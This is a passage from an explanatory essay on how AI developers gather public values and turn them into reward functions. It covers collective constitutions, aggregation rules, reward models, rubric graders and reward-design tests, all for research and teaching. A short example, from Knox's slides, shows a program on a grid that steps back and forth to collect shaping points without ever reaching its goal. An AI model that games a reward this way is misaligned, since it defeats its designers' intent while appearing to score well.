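Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. The two did equally well in tests of language and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Human raters found the company's model slightly more harmless, by a margin that implies they would prefer it about 53 per cent of the time. (The paper's table labels these figures "harmfulness", which would reverse the result.)

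With only one model for each constitution, chance could explain some of these differences, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. They also acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Participants voted for a list of rules without saying how much each should count.

According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the company adopted one of those rules from the public process in a deployed system, that the model should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Most of the other principles were still the ones Anthropic had published in May 2023. Anthropic has since replaced that list with a new constitution, which Fortune (2026) reported on in January. The company treats this constitution as the final authority on how its models should behave.

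### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

People can agree that an answer should be objective and still disagree about what an objective answer looks like. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project that avoided this problem by asking people about specific examples. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices.

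OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. A language model read the Spec and ranked the same answers by how well they seemed to follow it. The people and the model agreed about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two participants agreed with each other. The ranking model was also trained on human preferences, so it may have favoured popular answers for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

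Researchers and a language model then proposed changes based on patterns they found in the disagreements, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. According to OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), one accepted change, on political persuasion, allows political content for a broad audience "regardless of the political topic", provided that it does not exploit the characteristics of particular people. Many participants also wanted content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting (LLMBase, *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update*, 2025). It postponed a popular proposal to allow erotica for adults.

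OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling participants. Participants considered one request at a time and had no reason to think about what would happen if a campaign sent millions of such messages. A deliberative poll would have given them that information and asked them again. OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have approved of those proposals or accepted the reasons for refusing the others.

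The project therefore changed the document that describes how deployed models should behave, which is weaker than changing the models themselves. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training may lag behind updates to the Spec and that models can learn behaviour that conflicts with it. The company still lists collective alignment among its ways of getting public feedback, and its own staff approve every update.

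Some research builds principles from individual answers without any discussion among respondents. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a constitution whose general principles come from PRISM, a survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries. The paper compares these survey answers with the reasons that raters in another dataset gave for preferring particular responses. Words about fairness appeared in 11.5 per cent of the survey answers and 0.7 per cent of the raters' reasons, while words about directness appeared in 8.3 and 14.2 per cent respectively. Constitutions drawn from the two sources would thus have different priorities. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses the same survey, treats its answers as "top of mind" preferences, and a deliberation might start from these.

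### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) criticise the public constitution for mixing different kinds of statement. Participants had voted on sentences such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice", and it is hard to tell what someone who agrees with either one values. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as something a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for its own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for an evening with an old friend needs it to be open, which is a practical requirement, but wanting it to be quiet enough for a close conversation reflects a value.

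Their procedure starts with a difficult request, such as a Christian girl asking a chatbot whether she should have an abortion. A language model interviews each participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to and writes the answer on a "values card". For example, one person may want the chatbot to help the girl make her own choice without pushing an agenda, and another may want it to help her find people with more life experience. Supporters of opposite abortion policies might accept both values.

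Participants next see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. Each judgement becomes an arrow from one card to another, and the arrows form a "moral graph". The values that most arrows point to can guide the chatbot's answer. Because each arrow belongs to one situation, a value can be judged wiser in one situation and less wise in another, which a single list of principles does not allow.

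Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if it did not rank their own value as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although nobody had labelled these people experts.

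These results are promising, but participants who were satisfied with the procedure might not approve of what a chatbot does with it. They could not judge a chatbot's behaviour, because Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work. The interviewer could also make opponents look closer than they are. If it turns a firm belief that abortion is wrong into a question about finding wise people to talk to, the two sides may agree on the card and still disagree about abortion.

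### A program that drafts common ground

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe a more direct attempt to find agreement in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Their system, the Habermas Machine, takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair discussion can produce legitimate agreement. It works as follows:

1. The members of a small group each write an opinion on a political question.
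2. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select a winner.
4. Members criticise the winning statement in writing.
5. The language model uses the original opinions and the criticisms to write new drafts, and the members choose between revised statements.

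The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated the machine's clearer and less biased. Many participants changed their views, and groups tended to converge. A later trial with a demographically representative British sample produced similar results.

An analysis of the wording suggested that the successful statements incorporated the minority's objections while respecting the majority's position. This is encouraging, but 56 per cent is only a modest lead, and the human mediators were not professionals. The participants communicated only through the program, so they could not question each other. They may have converged because they understood the other side better, or because a fluent statement persuaded them.

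The machine was a research system that wrote statements about British public policy, and the study did not use them to change a deployed AI system. A designer could ask a similar program to draft candidate principles for a reward function, as long as people still vote on the drafts themselves. The machine's internal vote uses predicted rankings, so a prediction error can remove a good draft before anyone reads it.

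### Choosing without knowing one's own position

Some disagreement comes from self-interest. A lender's richer and poorer customers, for example, may each favour the rule that helps them. John Rawls proposed that people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", as if they did not know their own wealth, race, talents or other advantages.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested a simple version of this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. In five studies with 2,508 participants, people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help one group. In the game version, group members harvested trees, some in fields full of trees and others in fields with only a few. The assistant could either increase the group's total harvest by helping mostly in the rich fields or give priority to the worst-off members. Some participants knew which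 field they had when they chose the principle, and others did not.

Participants behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that favoured the worst-off, and they more often explained their choice in terms of fairness. Neither their politics nor their attitudes to risk adequately accounted for this difference. They were also more likely to keep their first choice when they learned their position and could choose again, even if changing it would have benefited them. This stability suggests that the veil can bring out something closer to a considered value.

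The participants who favoured the worst-off were applying a moral view that does not follow from the veil alone. Neuman points to a result by the economist John Harsanyi, who imagined a chooser with an equal chance of being anyone. Suppose help in a rich field adds 12 units of wood and help in a poor field adds 4. For someone who does not know which of four players she will be, helping the rich field is worth an average of 3 units and helping the poor field is worth 1. If she wanted to maximise her expected harvest, she would choose to help the rich field.

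Neuman also reports an objection from the philosophers Iris Marion Young and Charles Mills, who argue that abstract impartiality can hide real injustice. Someone who must forget her race must also forget what racism has done to her. The experiments avoid this problem because they assigned people positions in a game, and those positions had no history to forget. A hospital that used a veil would first need to tell participants about each group's experience, preferably through people from those groups.

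### Mean, median and a better option

After all this, people may still hold different weights, and the program needs one objective. Suppose the hospital has two goals, years of life gained and equal access. Priya and Sam each put a weight of 0.9 on years gained, and Ines puts 0.1 on it. The rest of each person's weight goes to equal access. Policy P scores 0.8 on years gained and 0.2 on equal access. Policy Q scores 0.6 and 0.8. If $w$ is the weight on years gained, then

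$$u(P) = 0.8w + 0.2(1-w) = 0.2 + 0.6w,$$
$$u(Q) = 0.6w + 0.8(1-w) = 0.8 - 0.2w.$$

The two are equal at $w = 0.75$. Above this P is better, and below it Q is better.

| Whose weight | $w$ | Value of P | Value of Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.62 | P |
| Sam | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.62 | P |
| Ines | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.78 | Q |
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 | Q |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.62 | P |

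The mean selects Q and the median selects P from the same answers. The median follows the majority, while the mean also takes account of how much each person would lose. Priya and Sam would each lose 0.12 if the hospital chose Q, while Ines would lose 0.52 if it chose P. This difference is a good argument for the mean if the numbers measure the same thing for each person. But all three scales run from 0 to 1 only because the designer built them that way, and the answers don't show that Ines's loss of 0.52 matters more than Priya and Sam's combined loss of 0.24.

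People can also gain by exaggerating when the mean is used. Suppose Ines's weight were 0.3, which makes the mean 0.7 and still selects Q. If Priya and Sam both claimed a weight of 1, the mean would rise to 0.77 and they would get P. The median already selects P, so their exaggeration would not change the result. With more than two goals, however, the median weights may not add up to 1. Three people with the weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) have a median of 0.3 for every goal, which leaves a tenth of the total unassigned.

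Before arguing about the rule, the hospital should look for another policy. One that scored 0.75 on years gained and 0.6 on equal access would be worth 0.735 to Priya and Sam and 0.615 to Ines. Priya and Sam would lose almost nothing compared with P, and Ines would gain a lot. People who only vote between P and Q cannot find this option, but an optimiser that has all three sets of weights can search for it. Averaging the weights first, as Zilberstein and colleagues did for hearts, discards the information about who would gain and who would lose.

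### One reward model is also an election

Training a reward model on many people's comparisons implicitly applies a voting rule, though designers may think they have avoided choosing one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if a standard reward model pools the answers of people who disagree, and every pair of outputs is equally likely to come up, the model ranks the outputs in the same order as the Borda rule. A company that pools its raters' answers may therefore be unknowingly using the same rule that the food charity in Pittsburgh chose openly.

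Suppose a borrower asks the lender's chatbot for help with a late payment. The chatbot could send a payment link, details of a hardship scheme, or both. Of 100 raters, 60 have never missed a payment, and they prefer the link alone, then both, then the scheme alone. The other 40 have missed payments, and they prefer both, then the scheme alone, then the link alone.

| Answer | Share preferring it to the link | To both | To the scheme | Average |
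|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Scheme | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The link beats each alternative by 60 to 40, so it would win a vote against any one of them. But the reward model gives the highest score to sending both, because that answer has the best average. A fitted Bradley–Terry model would predict that 58 per cent of raters prefer both to the link, when the true figure is 40 per cent.

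The result looks like a sensible compromise, but the link would have won if the engineers had left out the scheme on its own, which nobody ranks first. The engineers can therefore change the winner by changing the list of candidate answers. They also decide how many votes each rater has, since someone who labels 1,000 pairs has ten times the influence of someone who labels 100. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many datasets used to train language models assume a Bradley–Terry model, so the issue is widespread.

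Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that the model learn a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that people disagree, or that something missing from the model's input is affecting their answers. Researchers can also estimate each person's preferences separately, which lets a designer compare several voting rules before adopting one. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes such estimates for 2,387 people who had each given at least 20 responses.

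### Protecting the worst-off group

One such rule chooses the option whose worst-off person does best. For Priya, Sam and Ines, the lowest value is Ines's 0.26 under P and 0.62 under Q, so this rule selects Q. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They learn a separate reward model for each group of people with similar preferences, then train the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' rewards. They report that this improved results for minority groups by over 33 per cent without making them worse for the majority.

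The rule can impose large losses on some people for a smaller gain to others. Suppose the hospital discovers a policy that scores 0.99 on years gained and 0.57 on equal access. Priya and Sam would value it at 0.95, and Ines at 0.61. The rule would still choose Q, because Q's lowest value, 0.62, is higher than Ines's 0.61. Compared with the new policy, Priya and Sam would each lose 0.33 so that Ines could gain 0.17. The rule also gives great power to anyone who has extreme views or pretends to have them. A designer can soften it by maximising the average while requiring every group to reach a minimum.

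Designers also have to decide what "worst-off" means. Suppose most loan officers come to accept career breaks and a few still object. If the lender protects the least satisfied officers, it preserves their prejudice. The applicants are the ones who need protection, and their position depends on whether they get loans they can repay. Any system that treats its raters as the only people who matter can make the same mistake.

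### What a consensus can hide

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public constitution involves a kind of majority rule, since the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. The result can look like a consensus while leaving out what a minority wants.

Group-aware consensus partly addresses this, because it lets a large opinion group block a statement it dislikes. It protects a small group much less. If 35 of the 708 people in the larger group objected to a statement and everyone else agreed, the statement would still score about 0.95. The rule also cannot help a minority that needs something other people are indifferent to, because a statement without broad support never reaches the list. Minorities sometimes get that support, as the principle on disability shows, but they depend on other people's goodwill.

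Another reply is to allow more than one answer. OpenAI suggests that future work could define several default behaviours for different perspectives. This suits tone and style, where one user's choice barely affects anyone else. It can't settle who gets a kidney, and it handles political manipulation poorly, because the people a message targets did not choose the settings that produced it.

Designers can at least keep the disagreement visible. Huang and colleagues released their participants' votes without names, and OpenAI published its participants' responses, so other researchers can apply a different aggregation rule to the same answers and see what changes. A hospital could publish each group's weights along with the average, and say which patients would be treated differently under the alternatives.

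Some questions should perhaps never go to a vote. Neuman observes that a discriminatory policy could have strong public support and still be unjust. The hospital could decide in advance that no patient will lose priority because of race, and ask the public only how to weigh need against years gained. Somebody has to list the questions to exclude, and the people who lose a vote have the most reason to check that list.

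## Turning answers into a reward function

Once the hospital's committee has agreed how to weigh years gained against equal access, and has listed the questions that never go to a vote, the designers need to turn those decisions into a reward function that a program can be trained on. They can write a formula, which works best when a decision has a few measurable results. For qualities that people recognise but can't measure, such as tact, they can train a reward model on people's choices. Where people can explain what they are looking for, designers can write it down as principles and have a language model grade outputs against them.

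### A formula for rides to court

In the United States, someone who misses a court date may face arrest and days or weeks in jail. Some people miss court because they have no way to get there. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, studied how a public defender's office could allocate free rides. They took 22,283 cases from Santa Clara County, California, and used the older ones to estimate each client's chance of attending without help. They assumed that everyone who got a ride would attend and that rides cost $5 a mile.

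An office that wants the most court appearances for its money would rank clients by the gain in attendance per dollar. Suppose two clients each have a 60 per cent chance of attending unaided. A $10 ride for a client who lives 2 miles away adds 0.4 appearances on average, or 0.04 per dollar. A $40 ride for a client who lives 8 miles away also adds 0.4, or 0.01 per dollar. The ranking includes no preference for any group, but the county's Vietnamese residents tend to live farther from the courthouse than its white residents. In a simulation with a budget of about $80,000, the office would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. Officials' past decisions did not cause this gap, so correcting the records would not close it.

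People who dislike the gap may accept fewer appearances to reduce it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues write that preference into the utility of a policy $\pi$:

$$U(\pi) = E[r] - \sum_g \lambda_g \,\big|E[c \mid g] - E[c]\big|.$$

Here $r$ is the value of a decision and its result for one client, and $c$ is what the office spends on that client. For each group $g$, the second part subtracts $\lambda_g$ points for every dollar by which average spending on the group differs from average spending on everyone. If there were two groups of equal size, receiving $7.40 and $5.38 per person, the overall average would be $6.39. Each group would be $1.01 away from it, so with the same $\lambda$ for both, the total penalty would be $2.02\lambda$.

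The value $r$ can reflect other judgements. In one version, an appearance has a higher value if the client often encounters the police, because an open arrest warrant is then more likely to lead to jail.

With 1,000 types of client, ten groups and five possible actions, a computer can find the best policy under this formula in a second or two. If the formula could take any shape, the problem would be NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Designers therefore have a practical reason to keep the formula simple. They also need legal advice, because American law in some settings forbids optimising for equality between protected groups.

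### From a poll answer to a penalty

The formula's usefulness depends on the value of $\lambda$, which people can supply without seeing the symbol. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, polled 144 Americans about an imaginary city with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents live farther from the courthouse. In their simulation of such a city, the most efficient plan gets 730 more people to court and gives Black residents about 30 per cent of the rides, while a plan that gives them half the rides gets 710 more people to court.

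Only 19 per cent of respondents chose the most efficient plan. The most common choice was an equal split, and many people wanted more than half the rides to go to Black residents. The average share respondents chose for Black residents was 55 per cent.

A footnote in the earlier paper suggests showing policymakers a series of comparisons and then choosing the $\lambda$ that best fits their answers. The poll's figures are enough to show how this could work. Let $s$ be the percentage of rides that go to Black residents and $A(s)$ the number of extra appearances. The poll asked about rides rather than dollars, so the penalty here applies to rides:

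$$U(s) = A(s) - \lambda\,|50 - s|.$$

If someone prefers the equal split to the efficient plan, then $710 \ge 730 - 20\lambda$, so her $\lambda$ is at least 1. This means she would give up at least one appearance for each percentage point.

Intermediate plans narrow this down. Suppose $A(s) = 730 - 0.05(s-30)^2$, an invented curve that passes through both published points. Setting the slope of $U$ to zero gives a best share of $30 + 10\lambda$, capped at 50.

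| Share of rides a respondent prefers | Extra appearances | Implied $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 730 | 0 |
| 40% | 725 | 1 |
| 45% | 719 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 710 | 2 or more |
| 55% | 699 | None |

A respondent with a $\lambda$ of 1 is indifferent between the efficient plan and the equal split, but she prefers a 40 per cent share to either. A designer who showed her only the two extremes would not learn this preference.

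The last row is harder to handle. The average answer in the poll was 55 per cent, but no value of $\lambda$ makes that the best choice, because beyond 50 per cent the city loses appearances and the penalty also grows. A designer who chose the closest $\lambda$ would overrule everyone who wanted to favour the group that lives farther away, and might not notice. The designer can fix this by changing the formula to penalise distance from a target share other than 50 per cent, which the method allows.

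"Equal" is also ambiguous. Rides for Black residents cost more in this city, so equal numbers of rides mean unequal spending, and a designer has to ask which kind of equality people mean. A single $\lambda$ doesn't describe everybody, either. In another version of the poll, with 136 respondents, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that, on average, both Democrats and Republicans wanted about half the rides to go to Black residents, but people within each party differed widely.

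### Rewarding results rather than methods

Designers often add points for behaviour that usually leads to good results. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars and found this in at least 13 of them. Some rewards gave points for staying near the centre of the lane, and others took points away for changing lanes. A car that loses points for changing lanes has a reason not to move over when a pedestrian at the roadside is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues advise designers to specify how to measure outcomes and let the car learn how to achieve them.

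*How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, shows how badly a reward meant as a helpful hint can go wrong. In its example, a program has to reach a goal on a grid in as few steps as possible. If it loses one point per step until it arrives, its total is minus the number of steps it took. Suppose the designer instead gives it one point for every step towards the goal and nothing for other steps. The program can then step back and forth forever, collecting points without arriving.

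Even a sensible measure of results can include a hidden choice about how much partial success is worth. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a car for the fraction of the route it completes. A taxi service that always drops passengers halfway scores 0.5 on average, and so does one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Most passengers would much prefer the second. The lender faces the same problem if it counts the share of a debt that borrowers repay. Ten borrowers who each repay half get the same average score as five who repay everything and five who repay nothing, even though the two groups are in different positions.

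### Learning the reward from choices

To score how tactfully a chatbot answers a borrower who has fallen behind on payments, the lender would train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of replies. Such models usually use the Bradley–Terry formula, also called the logistic or Boltzmann model, in which the gap between two replies' scores determines how likely people are to choose the higher-scoring one. The options can also be sequences of actions, each scored by its total reward.

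Training adjusts the scores to reduce a loss of $-\ln P$ for each recorded choice, where $P$ is the probability the formula gives to the option the person picked. If reply $A$ scores 1 point more than reply $B$ and the person picks $A$, the loss is 0.31. If they pick $B$, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

Using this formula means assuming that people's mistakes are random and happen mostly when two options are close. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that real mistakes are often systematic. People respond to a question's framing, fear losses more than they value equal gains, and stay close to the first number they hear. The formula doesn't account for these patterns, so training treats them as part of what people want.

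The theory also includes a claim about what people add up. In a simple game, a delivery van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin, and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the game. The van starts ten moves from the goal. On one path, it makes four moves straight towards the goal. On the other, it makes four moves, collecting a coin and returning to where it started.

| Path | Points collected | Best total still possible | Sum | Shortfall from the best possible 40 |
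|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −4 | 44 | 40 | 0 |
| Out and back for a coin | −3 | 40 | 37 | 3 |

If people judge paths by the points they collect, the formula predicts that 73 per cent will prefer the detour, because −3 is higher than −4. If they judge by regret, meaning how far each path falls short of the best possible play, it predicts that 95 per cent will prefer the direct path. Most training methods assume that people judge by points. But *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks* (Knox) reports that, in 1,812 comparisons, regret predicted people's choices better than points did.

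Assuming the wrong theory of how people choose makes the reward function less accurate. If people choose by regret but engineers assume they choose by points, the engineers will mistake a preference for the direct path for evidence that coins are bad or that moving towards the goal is pleasant in itself. The difference between the theories mostly disappears when people judge one complete chatbot reply at a time, as companies have usually had them do. It will matter more as companies train models on long tasks, where a person may judge a few steps without seeing how the task ends.

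### Asking in a way that fits the formula

Researchers normally respond to a poor theory of choice by looking for a better one. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried changing how people answer. They taught participants how points were scored in a delivery game like the one above, so everyone knew the true reward, then asked them to compare pairs of paths.

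In one experiment, some participants saw each path's points or regret on the screen. In another, the researchers trained people to calculate one of these figures and base their choices on it. They also tested whether this training carried over to a new game with a spaceship. The easiest change was to reword the question. Instead of asking "Which path do you prefer?", the researchers asked some participants which path had better immediate outcomes and others which path reflected better decision-making.

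| Change | Basis of choice the researchers wanted | People in the group | Did choices fit it better? | Reward learned from the choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | Points | 39 | Yes | Better |
| Figures on screen | Regret | 43 | Yes | Better |
| Training | Points | 10 | Yes | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Points | 10 | Yes | Better |
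| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 | No | Better |
| New question | Points | 9 | Yes | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9 | Slightly, not significantly | Better |

Each row compares a group with a similar one that received no special treatment. The researchers judged the last column from graphs rather than with a statistical test, and most groups were very small. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training produced better rewards, but their results include one case where it made the reward worse. They attribute that case to a known weakness of the points theory, which can leave several rewards equally consistent with the same choices. They suspect that regret training failed to carry over because people got tired, and those participants reported more trouble concentrating.

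Rewording a question can also change people's answers in an unintended way. In a game with random tunnels, a question meant to make people think about where the van would be at the end of a path instead moved their answers significantly towards regret.

The researchers wanted to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. They could check this in the game because everyone worked from the same list of points. A borrower has no such list, and a lender that trains its raters to judge replies in a particular way may teach them new values along with the method.

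Changing the question raters are asked is still easy and useful. A lender that asks "Which reply do you prefer?" leaves each rater to decide whether that means the politest reply, the shortest or the most useful. It could instead ask which reply gives the borrower a better chance of clearing the debt. The lender would then be choosing the standard openly, and it could take that standard from the borrowers it had already consulted.

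### Written principles and a model that grades

When people can state the standard, designers may not need to collect thousands of comparisons. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a two-stage method in which a language model applies written principles to its own outputs.

1. A model answered requests designed to provoke harmful replies. Engineers then prompted it to criticise each reply in light of a principle, such as avoiding harm, and to rewrite it. They trained the model to reproduce the rewritten replies.
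2. The new model wrote two replies to each request. A language model read one of the principles and judged which reply followed it better. Engineers trained a reward model on these judgements, together with human comparisons of how helpful replies were, and then used it for reinforcement learning.

The second stage still learned a reward from comparisons. The main change was that a program made many of the choices by applying a written principle, where earlier methods had used a person. The standard was now visible, and engineers could change it by editing the principle and rerunning the program, without hiring new raters. The approach also allowed training on principles from members of the public.

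The documents have since grown much longer. Anthropic's 2026 constitution explains at length the reasons behind its guidance, so that a model can apply it to cases nobody listed. OpenAI's Model Spec sets an order of authority among the company, the developers who build on its models and the users, which helps when their instructions conflict. Engineers still have to turn either document into examples, comparisons or grades before it can affect training, because neither is a reward function.

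A rubric is one way to do that. It lists specific criteria for a good answer to a particular kind of request and gives points for each, and a language model marks whether a reply meets them. The lender could use this invented rubric when a borrower asks for help with a late payment:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the correct amount and due date | 3 |
| Explains the hardship scheme and how to apply | 3 |
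| Includes a working payment link | 2 |
| Suggests a new loan to cover the payment | −4 |

A reply with the amount and the link earns 5 of the 8 available points. A reply that also explains the scheme earns all 8, but advertising a new loan as well lowers its score to 4, below the simpler reply. The lender can include the scheme because borrowers who have missed payments said they needed to hear about it, even if most raters have never missed a payment and prefer just the link.

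Rubrics have their own weaknesses. A careless grader may award points to a reply that mentions the scheme only in its last line, in words no worried borrower would follow. Vague criteria are a worse problem. If the rubric only says "treats the borrower with respect", the grader has to apply an idea of respect it learned largely from human writing and ratings, so some of the old prejudice may return. The lender can have borrowers mark a sample of replies with the same rubric, compare their marks with the grader's, and rewrite the criteria where the two differ.

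The points also raise the earlier problem of how to set weights. Someone decided that explaining the scheme is worth as much as getting the amount right, and the lender should obtain that judgement as carefully as the hospital obtains its weights for kidneys.

### A test to run before training

A designer can find serious faults in a reward function by working through it by hand. Knox uses the example of a car trip with three possible results. Completing the trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing earns −50. These values rank the results correctly, and many designers would check nothing further.

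Now suppose the car has a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Its expected reward is

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4.$$

Staying parked earns 0, so training would favour a car that crashes on one trip in ten. If $p$ is the risk of a crash, driving and parking are equally good when

$$10(1-p) - 50p = 0,$$

which gives $p = 1/6$. This reward favours driving whenever the risk is lower than one in six.

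A designer can also work backwards, by asking people how much risk they would accept and then setting the penalty to match. If they would tolerate one crash in 10,000 trips, the penalty has to be about 100,000 instead of 50. People may find it much easier to say how much risk they would accept than to say how many completed trips would offset one crash.

Knox and colleagues applied these tests to published rewards for self-driving cars. For nine of the rewards, they could compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well and then crashes halfway. Seven gave the crashing car a higher total. This happens easily when a car earns points along the way. If it earns a point for each of four stretches of road before the crash and loses one point for crashing, it scores 3, while the parked car scores 0.

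The other two rewards ranked the crash below parking but allowed far too much risk. Even under the more cautious one, driving would score higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. Real-world standards don't apply to one of the nine papers, which concerned a racing video game, but they do apply to the other eight.

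Some designers deliberately set low penalties because an agent that loses 100,000 points for each crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the designer writes down the true reward first and keeps it separate from any temporary aids to training.

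The lender's reward has the same break-even point as the car's, because +1 and −5 are in the same proportion as 10 and −50. Whether that point is right for lending depends on the harm a default causes, and the reward counts the lender's loss but not the damage to the borrower's credit record. A borrower shown the one-in-six figure might point this out.

The same test works for a learned reward or a grader. The designer takes pairs of cases where everyone agrees which is better and checks that the better one scores higher. Few designers seem to run this test. Knox reports a survey of 24 experts in which 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error, which meant training a policy, looking at its behaviour and adjusting the reward. A reward tuned this way can work well with one training method but poorly with another.

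### Treating the written reward as evidence

Tests on paper only cover situations that somebody thinks of. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose a safeguard for situations that nobody anticipated. In their example, Alice, an engineer, writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so her reward doesn't account for lava. A robot that follows it literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

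Inverse reward design treats what Alice wrote as evidence of what she wanted. The robot assumes that she would probably write a reward that produces good behaviour, by her true standards, in the places she had in mind. If $w$ is her true reward and $\tilde w$ is the written one, the chance of her writing it is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\beta V_w(\tilde w)},$$

where $V_w(\tilde w)$ is the true value of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the places she designed it for, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out which true rewards are likely.

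Suppose there are only two candidates, one in which lava is harmless and one in which driving into it loses 100 points. Alice's test maps contained no lava, so both candidates make her written reward equally probable, and the robot can't use it to choose between them. If the robot gave lava a 1 per cent chance of being harmful before seeing her reward, that probability stays at 1 per cent afterwards.

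| Route | If lava is harmless | If lava is harmful | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six moves through lava | −6 | −106 | −7 | −106 |
| Ten moves around it | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

On average, the route through the lava still looks better, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which goes around the lava. In simulated worlds, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. All the robots did much worse when a classifier sorted every patch of ground into one of the familiar types, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

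This caution also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer a question will often be better. Their experiments were small and used simple rewards that they wrote or generated themselves, so they don't show how well the method handles the mistakes real designers make.

Inverse reward design suggests that if an applicant earns money in a way that appears in none of the files the lender had in mind, the software should pass the case to a person instead of trusting the score. This rule would not help applicants with career breaks, because it deals with situations the designers forgot, and prejudice in a reward usually concerns situations they know well. If the written reward subtracts points for a break, and the lender tested it on many files with breaks, the software has good reason to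 infer that the lender intended the penalty.

### Whether values fit into one number

All of these methods end with a single number for each result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is often a mistake, even for one person. A preference is a ranking of options, while a value such as honesty or fairness is a reason for ranking them a certain way. People construct preferences from their values when they face a particular choice, so their preferences can change with the context while their values stay the same. A system that records only the ranking loses the reason, which it would need in a new situation.

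They also argue that some values have no common scale. Suppose Ines can't decide whether a hospital should keep its promise of a kidney to one patient or give it to another who would gain two more years. If she valued the options equally, a third extra year would decide it for her, but she may still be unable to choose. No pair of numbers can describe her position, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

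Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learned rewards suit only narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. For other tasks, they would train each system to meet the standards that everyone with a stake in its social role has agreed on for that role.

People who build such systems have a practical answer, much of which predates this critique. The hospital has one kidney and must give it to somebody, and governments make comparable decisions all the time. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so cutting the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people is worth $116 per person. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every effect of a car journey in money in this way, so that designers can add the effects up without inventing weights. They also mention methods that train for several goals at once and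 set the weights later.

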